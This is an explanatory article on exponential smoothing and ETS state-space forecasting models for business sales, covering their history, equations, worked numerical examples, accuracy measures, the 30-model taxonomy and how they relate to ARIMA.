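# Exponential smoothing state-space (ETS) models and their selection by information criteria in business forecasting

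## The forecasting job and simple exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing forecasts a series of numbers, such as a product's monthly sales, by keeping an estimate of the series' current level and correcting it a little after each new observation. ETS models express this method as statistical models. ETS stands for error, trend and seasonal component, and the family has 30 members, which differ in whether they include a trend or a seasonal pattern and in how the parts combine. Software can fit several of them to a product's history and keep the one with the lowest score on an information criterion, a number that falls as the fit improves and rises with each quantity the software has to estimate.

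The smoothing methods date from the 1950s, and their statistical form followed about forty years later. In *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2008) still ranked the methods as the most popular forecasting methods in business and industry.

### A forecast for every product

A firm that holds stock needs rules for when to reorder each item and how much to order, and those rules depend on a forecast of near-term sales. Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, described firms applying such rules every month or week to tens or sometimes hundreds of thousands of products. The forecasting method therefore had to be quick and cheap, require little stored data per product, and make it easy to add the latest sales figure. Winters used only each item's own sales history. A model that included prices, advertising and competitors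 might do better, but someone would have to build one for each application.

The numbers have grown since. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, put Walmart at roughly 200,000 products and more than 10,000 stores, which makes 2 billion combinations of product and store. Retailers also look at the same demand over different periods. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, list daily store orders, promotions planned in blocks of six to twelve weeks, and supplier reviews covering 26 or 52 weeks of volume. Most items sell slowly. In the grocery categories Iyer and Dabbeeru took from the Dominick's chain, 11 to 21% of the items account for 80% of unit sales, and the long tail sells a few units a week or none.

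Smaller firms have fewer series to forecast but often have nobody to model them. In *Automated Demand Forecasting in small to medium-sized enterprises*, Gärtner, Lippert and Konigorski (2024) built an automatic monthly forecasting system for companies without data scientists. One company supplied sales data for 51 products, covering at most six years. When the researchers cut the data at the start of 2020 to forecast the following 18 months, four products had less than a year of history left. They published errors for four example products, each forecast by four methods. The error, scaled by the range of sales, was between 0.12 and 0.22 for a product with a clear seasonal pattern and between 0.41 and 0.88 for one with a short history. With only one product of each kind, the gap is just an illustration, but the reason for it is general. In less than a year of monthly data, no calendar month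 occurs twice, so a seasonal peak can't be distinguished from a one-off rise in sales.

### Level, trend, season and the naive forecasts

Forecasters describe a sales series by up to three components. The level is the series' current value with random ups and downs removed. The trend is the change in the level per period. The seasonal component is the pattern that repeats every cycle. The seasonal period, m, is the number of observations in one cycle, such as 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern.

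Two simple forecasts serve as benchmarks for other methods. The naive forecast repeats the last observation for every future month. The seasonal naive forecast uses the value from the same month a year earlier, so next December's forecast is last December's sales. Neither requires any estimation, so a method that cannot beat them is not worth using.

The naive forecast carries all of last month's noise forward, while an average over the whole history gives a month from five years ago as much weight as last month. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, in their textbook chapter *Exponential smoothing*, present the choice between them as a judgement about what moves the series. The last observation is the best guess if every movement is a lasting change of level, and the long-run average is best if every movement is noise around a fixed level. Real sales contain both kinds of movement, so a sensible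 forecast lies somewhere between the two.

### The smoothing recursion

Simple exponential smoothing covers the case with a level and no trend or season. Write yₜ for the sales of month t and ℓₜ for the level estimated at the end of that month. The forecast for month t is the level from the month before, ℓₜ₋₁, and the one-step error is the observation minus that forecast:

eₜ = yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁

The new level is the old one plus a fraction α (alpha) of the error, where α lies between 0 and 1:

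ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

This is the error-correction form. The sign of the error matters here, and textbooks disagree on it: Kolassa and colleagues' chapter *Error measures* defines an error as forecast minus demand, which in this equation would push the level away from the data. Replacing eₜ by yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ and collecting terms gives the weighted-average form:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

The old level is itself such an average, αyₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₂. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Simple exponential smoothing*, substitute it in, then do the same for the level before it, and so on back to the starting level ℓ₀. After n months the result is

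ℓₙ = αyₙ + α(1 − α)yₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²yₙ₋₂ + … + α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹y₁ + (1 − α)ⁿℓ₀

Each observation has 1 − α times the weight of the one after it, so the weights decay geometrically into the past, which is why the method is called "exponential". Together with the weight on ℓ₀, they add up to one. A six-month moving average gives equal weight to the last six months and no weight to earlier ones. It also requires more storage than the recursion, which updates the forecast using only the last level and the new sales figure.

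In this example, a product sold 100, 104, 98, 110, 107 and 112 units over six months, and the smoothing uses a starting level of 100 and α = 0.3.

| Month | Sales | Forecast | Error | Squared error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| 2 | 104 | 100.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 101.20 |
| 3 | 98 | 101.20 | −3.20 | 10.24 | 100.24 |
| 4 | 110 | 100.24 | 9.76 | 95.26 | 103.17 |
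| 5 | 107 | 103.17 | 3.83 | 14.68 | 104.32 |
| 6 | 112 | 104.32 | 7.68 | 59.02 | 106.62 |

The final level is 106.6, and the squared errors add up to 195.2. The forecast is 106.6 for month 7 and every month after it, because no new observation arrives to change the level. The weighted-average form gives the same figure. Month 6 has a weight of 30%, month 5 has 21%, month 4 has 14.7%, and month 1 has only 5.0%. The starting level has the 11.8% that remains after all six months are counted, which is more than the weight of any of the first three months. With a short history, the starting value therefore affects the forecast enough to deserve some care.

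Setting α to 1 makes the level equal to the latest observation, which gives the naive forecast. Its squared errors over these six months add up to 230. Setting α to 0 keeps the level at 100 throughout. Kolassa and colleagues judge that values up to about 0.2 typically work well for demand series, so the forecast in this example reacts a little faster than most products would need.

The last three errors in the table are all positive. This happens when sales climb and the forecasting rule has no trend, because the level follows the data upward but lags behind. It can also happen by chance, and six observations are too few to tell which explanation is right. A person or a procedure has to decide whether this product needs a trend, and has to make the same decision for each of several thousand other products.

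### From submarines to saucepans

Robert G. Brown, an operations analyst for the US Navy, developed the first version of exponential smoothing in 1944. According to Gardner's (2005) review, *Exponential smoothing*, Brown was tracking submarines so that destroyers could aim their depth charges. His tracking model, in essence simple exponential smoothing of a continuous signal, was used in a mechanical computing device that estimated the target's velocity and how far ahead of it to fire. In the early 1950s Brown adapted the method to data that arrive period by period, added ways to handle trend and season, and applied it to the demand for naval spare parts. The Navy adopted it throughout its inventory systems because it required less data storage than moving averages. Brown presented the work at a conference in 1956 and published a book on it in 1959. The International Institute of Forecasters'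 obituary, *Robert G Brown (1923−2013)*, called him the father of exponential smoothing.

Charles C. Holt, supported by the Office of Naval Research, independently developed a similar method for trends and a quite different one for seasonal data. He described the work in a 1957 research memorandum, which other researchers cited widely for decades although the full text remained unpublished (Ord, 2004, *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages*).

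The memorandum became famous through Winters, who tested its methods on real sales: seven years of monthly figures for a cooking utensil, five years of two-monthly figures for one colour and can size of paint, and seven years of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. He used the first two or three years of each series to set the starting values. For the rest, "pretending that the future was unknown", he forecast each period, compared the forecast with actual sales, and updated the model before moving to the next. The version with trend and seasonality forecast more accurately than a naive model and a conventional one. It also needed less storage than the better of those two, but slightly more computing time. The test covered only three series, and Winters tried different smoothing parameters on the same later periods, which made it easier to pass than a test with parameters fixed in advance.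 Practitioners have called the full version the Holt-Winters method ever since.

### How forecasters judge a forecast

Winters's procedure is close to what forecasters now call rolling-origin evaluation. A method can follow the past closely and still forecast badly, so forecasters withhold the most recent observations, fit the method to the earlier ones and measure its errors on the withheld ones. The forecast origin is the last month the method may use. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns against relying on a single origin, since one outlier or sudden shift in the withheld months can make a poor method look better than a good one. With a rolling origin, the forecaster makes forecasts from one month, moves the origin forward, forecasts again, and averages the errors over all the origins. Even so, Hewamalage and colleagues describe evaluation as surprisingly complicated, partly because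 most error measures fail on some kinds of series.

Errors measured in units can't be compared across products, because missing by 10 is trivial for an item that sells 5,000 a month and bad for one that sells 12. One remedy is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average of the observation and the forecast, then averages these percentages over the withheld months. It works poorly for slow sellers, because when a month's sales are zero, any forecast above zero has an error of 200%, whether it was 1 unit or 50.

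Another remedy is to compare with the naive forecast. Dividing each error by the naive error for the same month fails whenever the naive forecast happens to be almost right, and Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, point out that such ratios can have an undefined mean and infinite variance. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, which averages the naive errors over the fitting data first and divides afterwards:

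MASE = (mean absolute error on the withheld months) ÷ (mean absolute one-step naive error on the fitting data)

For seasonal series, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, put the seasonal naive error in the denominator of the MASE. In the running example, the absolute month-to-month changes are 4, 6, 12, 3 and 5 units, so the naive error averages 6. Suppose the product then sells 109 units in month 7 and 115 in month 8. The forecast of 106.6 misses by 2.4 and 8.4, or 5.4 on average, so the MASE is 5.4/6 = 0.90. The sMAPE is 4.9%.

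A MASE below one means that the forecast errors are smaller on average than the naive errors in the fitting data. This is hard to achieve many months ahead, because the denominator is still the average error of naive forecasts made one month ahead (or, in the seasonal version, one year ahead). A forecast with a MASE of 1.3 twelve months ahead may still be more accurate than the naive forecast at the same horizon.

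Much of the evidence on forecasting methods comes from the M competitions, public contests that have compared methods on large sets of real series since 1982.

### Methods and models

Brown and Winters used simple exponential smoothing as a method, meaning a rule that turns past sales into one number for each future month. A planner can't use it to find the chance of selling more than 120 units next month. A model adds an assumption about how the sales arise, such as that each month's sales equal the previous level plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and constant variance. This gives a probability distribution for each future month's sales. In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Juan Ramón Trapero Arenas makes the same distinction between smoothing methods, which give only point forecasts, and smoothing models, which also give prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain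 the future value with a stated probability).

The distinction between a method and a model matters for choosing among the forms automatically. Squared error on the fitting data is not a sound basis for the choice, because a richer method nearly always fits better. Holt's trend method gives exactly the forecasts of simple smoothing when its trend starts at zero and never changes, so its best fit can never be worse, even if the product has no trend. Firms also compare methods on withheld data, which requires no model. But holding back a year from a product with two years of sales leaves too little data to see a season repeat. An information criterion such as the AIC (Akaike's information criterion) uses the whole history and penalizes the richer form for its extra parameters. It is calculated from the likelihood, the probability density that a model assigns to the observed data, so it cannot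 be applied to a method without a model.

Winters did not address which series exponential smoothing suits best, but John Muth did in another 1960 article. For decades, the better-known answers came from ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models, which forecast a series from its own past values and past errors, usually after differencing it. Simple smoothing gives the same forecasts as one of these models, ARIMA(0,1,1). Gardner recalls that as late as 1985, many believed forecasters should disregard exponential smoothing because it was either a special case of ARIMA or an ad hoc procedure with no statistical rationale.

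Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1997) and Hyndman, Koehler, Snyder and Grose (2002) set out models with a single source of random error that reproduce the smoothing methods, including those with multiplicative seasonality. Gardner describes the resulting class as broader than ARIMA, which reverses the earlier argument that smoothing was a special case of ARIMA. The models gave each smoothing method a likelihood, so software could compute an AIC for every one from the same sales history.

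## Writing the model: error, trend and seasonal components

Giving the errors a probability distribution turns simple smoothing into a statistical model. The same is true for smoothing methods with a trend or a seasonal pattern. The three letters of an ETS label show which forms of the error, trend and seasonal components the forecaster chose.

### From simple smoothing to ETS(A,N,N)

In simple smoothing, each month's sales are the old level plus the one-step error, yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + eₜ. This is true of any series at all, because eₜ is just whatever the forecast missed. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a textbook chapter, gets a model by assuming that the errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance σ². With εₜ for an error of this kind, the model is

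yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

The first line is the measurement equation, which links the observed sales to the level. The second is the state equation, which moves the level forward one month. A state is a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the level, the trend or a seasonal effect. Both lines contain the same random error, the "innovation", so forecasters call this an innovations state-space model. Its label, ETS(A,N,N), means that it has additive error, no trend and no seasonal component.

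In this model's equations, α is also the share of each error that permanently changes the level. In month 4 of the running example, the level was 100.24 and the product sold 110 units, an error of 9.76. With α = 0.3, the level rises permanently by 2.93 units, and the other 6.83 affect only month 4.

A multiplicative-error model expresses the error as a fraction of the forecast, εₜ = (yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁)/ℓₜ₋₁. Rearranging gives ETS(M,N,N):

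yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁(1 + εₜ)

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁(1 + αεₜ)

The month 4 error is now 9.74% of the forecast, and the new level is 100.24 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.0974) = 103.17, the same as in the additive model. The two models differ in how large an error is likely when sales are high or low, which affects fitting and prediction intervals.

### Adding a trend and damping it

Holt's method adds a trend, written bₜ. Its additive-error model is ETS(A,A,N):

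yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + βεₜ

Holt's trend equation is a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the previous trend, bₜ = β*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β*)bₜ₋₁. The level changes by bₜ₋₁ + αεₜ, so the equation simplifies to bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβ*εₜ, and ETS writes αβ* as β. Some programs report β and others β*, so a planner who copies a parameter from one to the other can get the wrong trend without any warning. The Greek letters also vary between sources. Gardner uses γ for the trend parameter and δ for the seasonal one, whereas ETS uses γ for the seasonal parameter.

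Simple smoothing left three positive errors in a row at the end of the running example. If we add a trend that starts at 2, with a starting level of 98, α = 0.3 and β = 0.05, the last three errors become 5.5, −1.2 and 2.2, and the sum of squared errors over the six months falls from 195 to 86. The final level is 110.5 and the final trend is 2.09, so the forecasts are 112.6 for month 7, 114.6 for month 8 and about 2.1 more for each month after that. The better fit doesn't prove that the product has a trend, because the starting trend of 2 was chosen from the same six observations.

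A straight line is a risky forecast for sales two years ahead, because few products grow by the same amount forever. In 1985 Gardner and McKenzie introduced the damped trend, in which each month's step is φ (phi) times the one before. The model is ETS(A,A_d,N), where the subscript d stands for "damped":

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

bₜ = φbₜ₋₁ + βεₜ

To forecast h months ahead from month n, the forecaster sets the future errors to zero and runs the equations forward. The forecast is ℓₙ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₙ. When φ is below one, the sum in brackets approaches φ/(1 − φ) as h grows, so the forecast levels off. For a trend of 2 per month and φ = 0.9, the amount added to the current level is 1.8 after one month and about 12.9 after twelve, and it approaches 18 as h grows.

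| Months ahead | Undamped trend | Damped trend, φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 40.0 | 15.8 |
| Limit | none | 18.0 |

The forecast depends heavily on φ. At φ = 0.98, the same trend adds 17.9 over ten months, only slightly less than the straight line would, and the total approaches 98 as the horizon grows. With φ = 1 the model is Holt's, and with φ = 0 it is simple smoothing.

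Two versions of the damped forecast are in use. The 2002 framework of Hyndman, Koehler, Snyder and Grose starts damping the trend at the second step. In the example, this adds 13.0 over ten months, with a limit of 20. Gardner saw no statistical reason for the change, given how well the standard version had performed. The formulas in OTexts' *A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods* damp from the first step, as the equations above do. tsmodels' *tsets package*, the manual for an R package, prints a forecast formula with φʰbₙ in place of the whole sum. That formula would add only 0.7 after ten months and contradicts the state equations on the same page, which imply 11.7.

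### Additive and multiplicative seasons

A seasonal model has one seasonal value for each month of the year. An additive value is a number of units above or below the level, and a multiplicative value is a factor, such as 1.4 for a month that sells 40% more than average. The two most familiar forms, with seasonal period m, are:

| | ETS(A,A,A) | ETS(M,A,M) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋ₘ + εₜ | yₜ = (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)sₜ₋ₘ(1 + εₜ) |
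| Level | ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αεₜ | ℓₜ = (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)(1 + αεₜ) |
| Trend | bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + βεₜ | bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + β(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)εₜ |
| Season | sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ + γεₜ | sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ(1 + γεₜ) |

Writing φbₜ₋₁ for every bₜ₋₁ gives the damped versions, and deleting the trend gives ETS(A,N,A) and ETS(M,N,M).

If a product's level is 100 and its sales are 140 in December and 70 in February, the seasonal terms are +40 and −30 in an additive model and 1.4 and 0.7 in a multiplicative one. Both models give the same sales figures at a level of 100, but different ones at any other level.

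| Level | December, +40 | December, ×1.4 | February, −30 | February, ×0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 28 | −10 | 14 |
| 100 | 140 | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| 200 | 240 | 280 | 170 | 140 |

If the product's sales double, the additive and multiplicative models' December forecasts differ by 40 units. If sales fall to a fifth of their old level, the additive model forecasts negative sales in February.

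The same forecast error updates the level, the trend and the current month's seasonal factor. Suppose the level is 200 before December, the trend is 2 and the December factor is 1.4, so that ETS(M,A,M) forecasts 202 × 1.4 = 282.8. If actual sales are 300, the relative error is 6.1%. With α = 0.3, β = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the level rises to 205.7, the trend to 2.6 and the December factor to 1.409. The other eleven factors don't change. Each month's factor gets only one correction a year, or five in five years of data, so its starting value matters for a long time.

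The starting seasonal values add up to zero in the additive case and to m in the multiplicative case. Updating them one at a time breaks this rule, and part of the level can end up in the seasonal values. According to Gardner, forecasters who care only about accuracy have no reason to restore the sum in the additive methods, because the errors in the level and the season cancel in the forecast. He left the question open for the multiplicative methods. A planner who wants to report the level itself does need to restore the sum. Archibald and Koehler tested 401 monthly series from the first M competition and found components more than 5% off in 12 of them.

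The multiplicative equations also differ slightly from the ones Winters published. Winters updated a month's seasonal factor by dividing that month's sales by the new level, whereas the ETS model uses the level and trend from the month before, as Holt had done in 1957. Gardner reports that Koehler and colleagues found the difference was small as long as all three smoothing parameters were below about 0.3. They also warned that the ETS version can produce negative seasonal factors unless the forecast errors vary much less than the data.

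### Reading the letters from a sales series

The third letter is usually the easiest to judge by eye. Suppose a product averages 100, 150 and 200 units a month in successive years, and sells 140, 210 and 280 in December. December's excess over the year's average grows from 40 to 60 to 80 units, but its ratio to that average stays at 1.4, so the seasonality is multiplicative (M). A constant excess of 40 units would be additive (A), and a December that is high one year and low the next is no evidence of a seasonal pattern (N). If the yearly average hardly changes, the data can't distinguish A from M, and the choice makes little difference to forecasts for the next few months.

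The forecaster chooses the middle letter by looking at how the level moves after seasonality is removed. N fits a level that wanders with no lasting direction, and A fits one that gains or loses a similar number of units each month. A_d has the same recent slope as A, but its forecast flattens, so the history alone is often little help in choosing between them. M stands for growth by a constant percentage. A level of 100 growing by 2% a month reaches 161 after two years, against 148 if it grows by 2 units a month.

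The first letter gives the error type, which is either multiplicative or additive. If one-step forecast errors are around 5 units when a product sells 100 and around 20 when it sells 400, they are 5% of sales in both cases and the error is multiplicative. If they stay around 5 units at both sales levels, the error is additive. The difference is hard to see without a forecast to measure errors against, and a short series with a stable level may contain no evidence of which type applies.

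A fitted model can be read the same way. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* fits quarterly cement production from 1988 to 2007, and the software selects ETS(M,N,M) with α = 0.73 and γ = 0.0001. The level follows each new quarter closely, while the seasonal pattern is practically fixed. The four starting seasonal factors add up to four, as they should, and run from 0.915 to 1.044, so the weakest quarter is about 8.5% below average. The standard deviation of the relative error is 5.8%. In contrast, tsmodels fits ETS(A,A,A) to weekly US gasoline supply with an α of only 0.03, so the level responds little to each new week. The trend is nearly constant, adding about 2.8 thousand barrels a day each week. The seasonal effects run from 511 thousand barrels a day below the level to 404 thousand above it.

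### The general form

All of these equations are cases of one pair. Let xₜ be the list of states at the end of month t: the level, the trend and the last m seasonal values. Then

yₜ = w(xₜ₋₁) + r(xₜ₋₁)εₜ

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁) + g(xₜ₋₁)εₜ

The function w gives the one-step forecast, r scales the error, f carries the states forward, and g sets how much the error changes them. For ETS(A,N,N), w and f both equal the level, r is 1 and g is α. ETS(M,N,N) has the same w and f, but r is the level and g is α times the level.

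The pair of equations comes from Ord, Koehler and Snyder's *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models* (1995), the working paper behind their 1997 article. They were looking for a model for the multiplicative Holt-Winters method, which had been used for 35 years without one, so that they could calculate correct prediction intervals. They found the general pair while trying to simplify the mathematics.

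They also proved that the starting states, the parameters and the data together determine every error and every later state. Given the starting states and the first month's sales, the measurement equation has only one unknown, ε₁. Solving for it and putting it into the state equation gives the states at the end of month 1, and repeating these two steps gives the states for each later month in the data. Running the smoothing method on a series therefore produces all the errors needed for the likelihood.

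The standard ETS family sets the function r to either 1 or the forecast, but intermediate choices are possible. Errors often grow with sales, but less than proportionally, and the working paper allows for this by setting r to the forecast raised to a power. With a power of one half, a product that sells four times as much has errors twice as large. tsmodels includes such a model, due to Koehler, Snyder and Ord, with separate powers for the trend-adjusted level and for the season.

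### Fifteen methods, thirty models

In 1969, C. Carl Pegels classified the smoothing methods by their trend and seasonal components, each of which can be absent, additive or multiplicative. That gives nine methods. Gardner added the damped additive trend in 1985, which made twelve. Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues matched each method in the classification to a state-space model that gives the same forecasts in *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2000), a working paper that became the 2002 article. Each method has one model with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors, so the twelve methods gave 24 models. James Taylor added the damped multiplicative trend in 2003, which brought the totals to 15 methods and 30 models.

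| Trend | No season (N) | Additive season (A) | Multiplicative season (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (N) | Simple exponential smoothing | N,A | N,M |
| Additive (A) | Holt's linear method | Additive Holt-Winters | Multiplicative Holt-Winters |
| Additive damped (A_d) | Damped trend method | A_d,A | Damped Holt-Winters |
| Multiplicative (M) | M,N | M,A | M,M |
| Multiplicative damped (M_d) | M_d,N | M_d,A | M_d,M |

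The ETS label puts an A or an M, for additive or multiplicative error, in front of each cell's two letters. Multiplicative Holt-Winters can therefore be either ETS(A,A,M) or ETS(M,A,M), so the name "Holt-Winters" alone doesn't identify a model.

In the multiplicative-trend rows, bₜ is a growth factor, and the forecast h months ahead is the level times bₙ to the power h. Taylor's version damps the exponent, so with growth of 2% a month and φ = 0.9, the forecast never rises more than 19.5% above the current level.

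Opinion is divided on the two multiplicative trend rows. Gardner called Taylor's damped version the most important practical advance in exponential smoothing since 1985, but his praise did not extend to the undamped version, which is clearly riskier at long horizons. OTexts leaves out both on the ground that they tend to forecast poorly, which reduces the family to nine methods and eighteen models.

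### Numerically unstable forms

Some combinations cause trouble whatever their forecasting record. Consider ETS(A,N,M), which has an additive error and a multiplicative season:

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁sₜ₋ₘ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αεₜ/sₜ₋ₘ

sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ + γεₜ/ℓₜ₋₁

In ETS(A,N,M), the level equation divides the error by the seasonal factor and the seasonal equation divides it by the level, so a small factor or level can cause a large update. Suppose a swimwear line has a level of 100 and a January factor of 0.05, so the January forecast is 5 units. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 units in every month and the level's smoothing parameter is 0.3, a one-standard-deviation error in January moves the level by 0.3 × 10/0.05 = 60 units. If the factor were zero, the level update would be undefined. In ETS(M,N,M), the standard deviation of the errors is proportional to the forecast. If it is 10% of the forecast,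 a one-standard-deviation error in January is half a unit and moves the level by 3 units.

The same problem affects the nine models that combine an additive error with a multiplicative trend, a multiplicative seasonal component, or both. It also affects the two that combine a multiplicative error and a multiplicative trend, damped or not, with an additive seasonal component. Excluding these eleven leaves nineteen models, and excluding the remaining models with a multiplicative trend leaves fifteen.

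Zeros and negative values in the data rule out many more models. A multiplicative-error model divides each error by the forecast, so its forecasts must stay safely above zero. A run of months without sales pulls the level towards zero, and each error is then divided by a very small number. If the forecast falls below zero, the relative error changes sign and is no longer meaningful. Multiplicative seasons and trends also fail at zero, because a percentage of zero is zero. This leaves the six fully additive models: ETS(A,N,N), ETS(A,A,N), ETS(A,A_d,N) and the same three with an additive season. The restriction is a real loss for a slow-selling item with a few empty months, because its seasonal swings may well be proportional to its level.

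Even positive data don't quite fit a multiplicative model with normal errors, since a normal distribution allows errors below −100%, which would make the value negative. Ord and colleagues accepted this because they thought people would use the Holt-Winters method only on series well away from zero. But some of their simulated series reached zero or below, and they had to discard those runs. *ADAM is Augmented Dynamic Adaptive Model*, the manual page of a newer R function, lists the log-normal, inverse Gaussian and gamma distributions as alternatives to the normal, and all three exclude negative values.

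### What the error type changes

Planners long ignored the error letter because it seemed to make no difference to the forecast, and for given parameters and starting states it makes none. In month 4 of the running example, the additive and multiplicative models both raise the level to 103.17, and under these conditions their levels match in every month of every series. OTexts likewise describes the point forecasts as identical if the two models use the same smoothing parameter values.

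In practice the software estimates the parameters separately for each model, and Gardner calls it improbable that the two sets of estimates will coincide. Fitting the additive model usually means minimizing squared errors in units, while fitting the multiplicative model usually means minimizing squared relative errors. A miss of 10 units counts the same in the additive fit whatever the forecast. In the multiplicative fit it is a 20% error when the forecast is 50 and a 5% error when the forecast is 200, so its square counts sixteen times as much in the low month. For a product that has grown fourfold, the multiplicative fit therefore gives far more weight to the early, small months when estimating α. The point forecasts then differ, though often not by much.

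The models differ more in their forecast uncertainty. The one-step error variance is σ² in ETS(A,N,N) and ℓₜ₋₁²σ² in ETS(M,N,N). Suppose both models have an error standard deviation of 6 units when the level is 100. At a level of 400, the standard deviation is still 6 units in the additive model but 24 in the multiplicative one. A firm that sets its safety stock from the wrong model will then hold either four times what it needs or a quarter of it. In models with trend and seasonal components, the multiplicative error also scales with those components, so the forecast for a busy December is less certain, in units, than the forecast for a quiet February. Prediction intervals several months ahead require further formulas or simulation.

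### ARIMA equivalents

In the label ARIMA(p,d,q), p counts the past values, q the past errors, and d the rounds of differencing, each of which replaces the values by their changes. The match between simple smoothing and ARIMA(0,1,1) takes two lines to derive. The month-to-month change in sales is yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = (ℓₜ₋₁ − ℓₜ₋₂) + εₜ − εₜ₋₁, and the level changed by αεₜ₋₁, so

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = εₜ − (1 − α)εₜ₋₁

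This model has one difference, one past error and no past values. OTexts gives the corresponding parameters for the trend models, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the coefficients on the last error and the one before it.

| ETS model | ARIMA model | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| ETS(A,N,N) | (0,1,1) | θ₁ = α − 1 |
| ETS(A,A,N) | (0,2,2) | θ₁ = α + β − 2, θ₂ = 1 − α |
| ETS(A,A_d,N) | (1,1,2) | φ₁ = φ, θ₁ = α + φβ − 1 − φ, θ₂ = (1 − α)φ |

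The additive seasonal models also have ARIMA equivalents, but these are unwieldy. For monthly data, ETS(A,A,A) corresponds to an ARIMA model with a regular and a seasonal difference and thirteen past errors, whose coefficients all follow from α, β and γ. The smoothing form is a more compact way to write the same model. Gardner doubts that anyone would ever find such an ARIMA model by the usual procedure of inspecting correlations in the data.

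The other 24 ETS models have no ARIMA equivalent because they multiply states by each other or by the error, whereas an ARIMA model is linear, with errors of constant variance. For example, Ord and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Abraham and Ledolter that no ARIMA model reproduces both the forecasts and the updating equations of multiplicative Holt-Winters.

Some ARIMA models also have no ETS equivalent. Every ETS model is non-stationary, so its level has no fixed mean to return to, whereas some ARIMA models describe series that return to their average after each disturbance. An ARIMA(2,0,2) model can also describe the cycles of no fixed calendar length found in some business data, and tsmodels gives it as an example of a model with no smoothing counterpart. Gardner's verdict that the smoothing models form a broader class than ARIMA therefore applies to the general pair of equations with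 one error, which can express any ARIMA model. The thirty ETS models overlap with ARIMA, but neither family contains the other.

### One source of error or two

Before Ord, Koehler and Snyder, statisticians usually justified simple smoothing with a model that has two errors. John Muth's version of 1960 is

yₜ = ℓₜ + νₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

Here νₜ is temporary noise, such as a customer happening to buy this month instead of next, and ηₜ is a lasting shift in demand. The two are independent. The forecaster sees only their combined effect and can't tell how much of a good month will last. Simple smoothing gives the best forecast, and the best α depends on q, the variance of the lasting shifts divided by the variance of the noise. *Conventional State Space Models*, a chapter in the 2008 book by Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, gives a formula for α that rearranges to q = α²/(1 − α). An α of 0.3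 corresponds to q = 0.13, so if the noise has a standard deviation of 10 units, the lasting shifts have a standard deviation of about 3.6 units.

Many people find Muth's model a more natural description of sales because some surprises last and others don't, whereas in ETS(A,N,N) the same share of every surprise lasts. Yet for α between 0 and 1, the two models imply the same correlations between monthly changes, so with normal errors nobody can tell from the sales data alone which model produced the series, however long it is. The single-error model also allows α above 1, where a rise tends to be followed by another rise. Muth's model can't produce this pattern, because its independent noise makes consecutive changes either negatively correlated or uncorrelated.

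The strict equivalence does not extend to seasonal models. The same chapter compares the standard additive seasonal model with its counterpart that has an independent error for each component, and finds that the two can agree only when the variance of the seasonal error is zero. Otherwise they are different models, and data could in principle favour either.

F. R. Johnston objected in 2000 that the single-error form of simple smoothing is an estimation procedure, not a model. The objection has some force, because the state equation of ETS(A,N,N) is the updating rule of simple smoothing with εₜ in place of the forecast error. It can look as though the rule for forecasting demand was simply adopted as a description of how demand behaves. Muth instead started with a description of demand and derived the updating rule from it.

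Snyder, Koehler and Ord replied that both forms are special cases of a more general state-space model, which allows any correlation between the error in the measurement equation and the errors in the state equations. Setting the correlations to zero gives Muth's form, and making them perfect gives the single-error form. Zero correlation is also a restriction, and it is no more obviously true of sales than perfect correlation. The single-error equations also qualify as a statistical model by the usual standard, because they assign a probability to every possible series and can be used to simulate sales.

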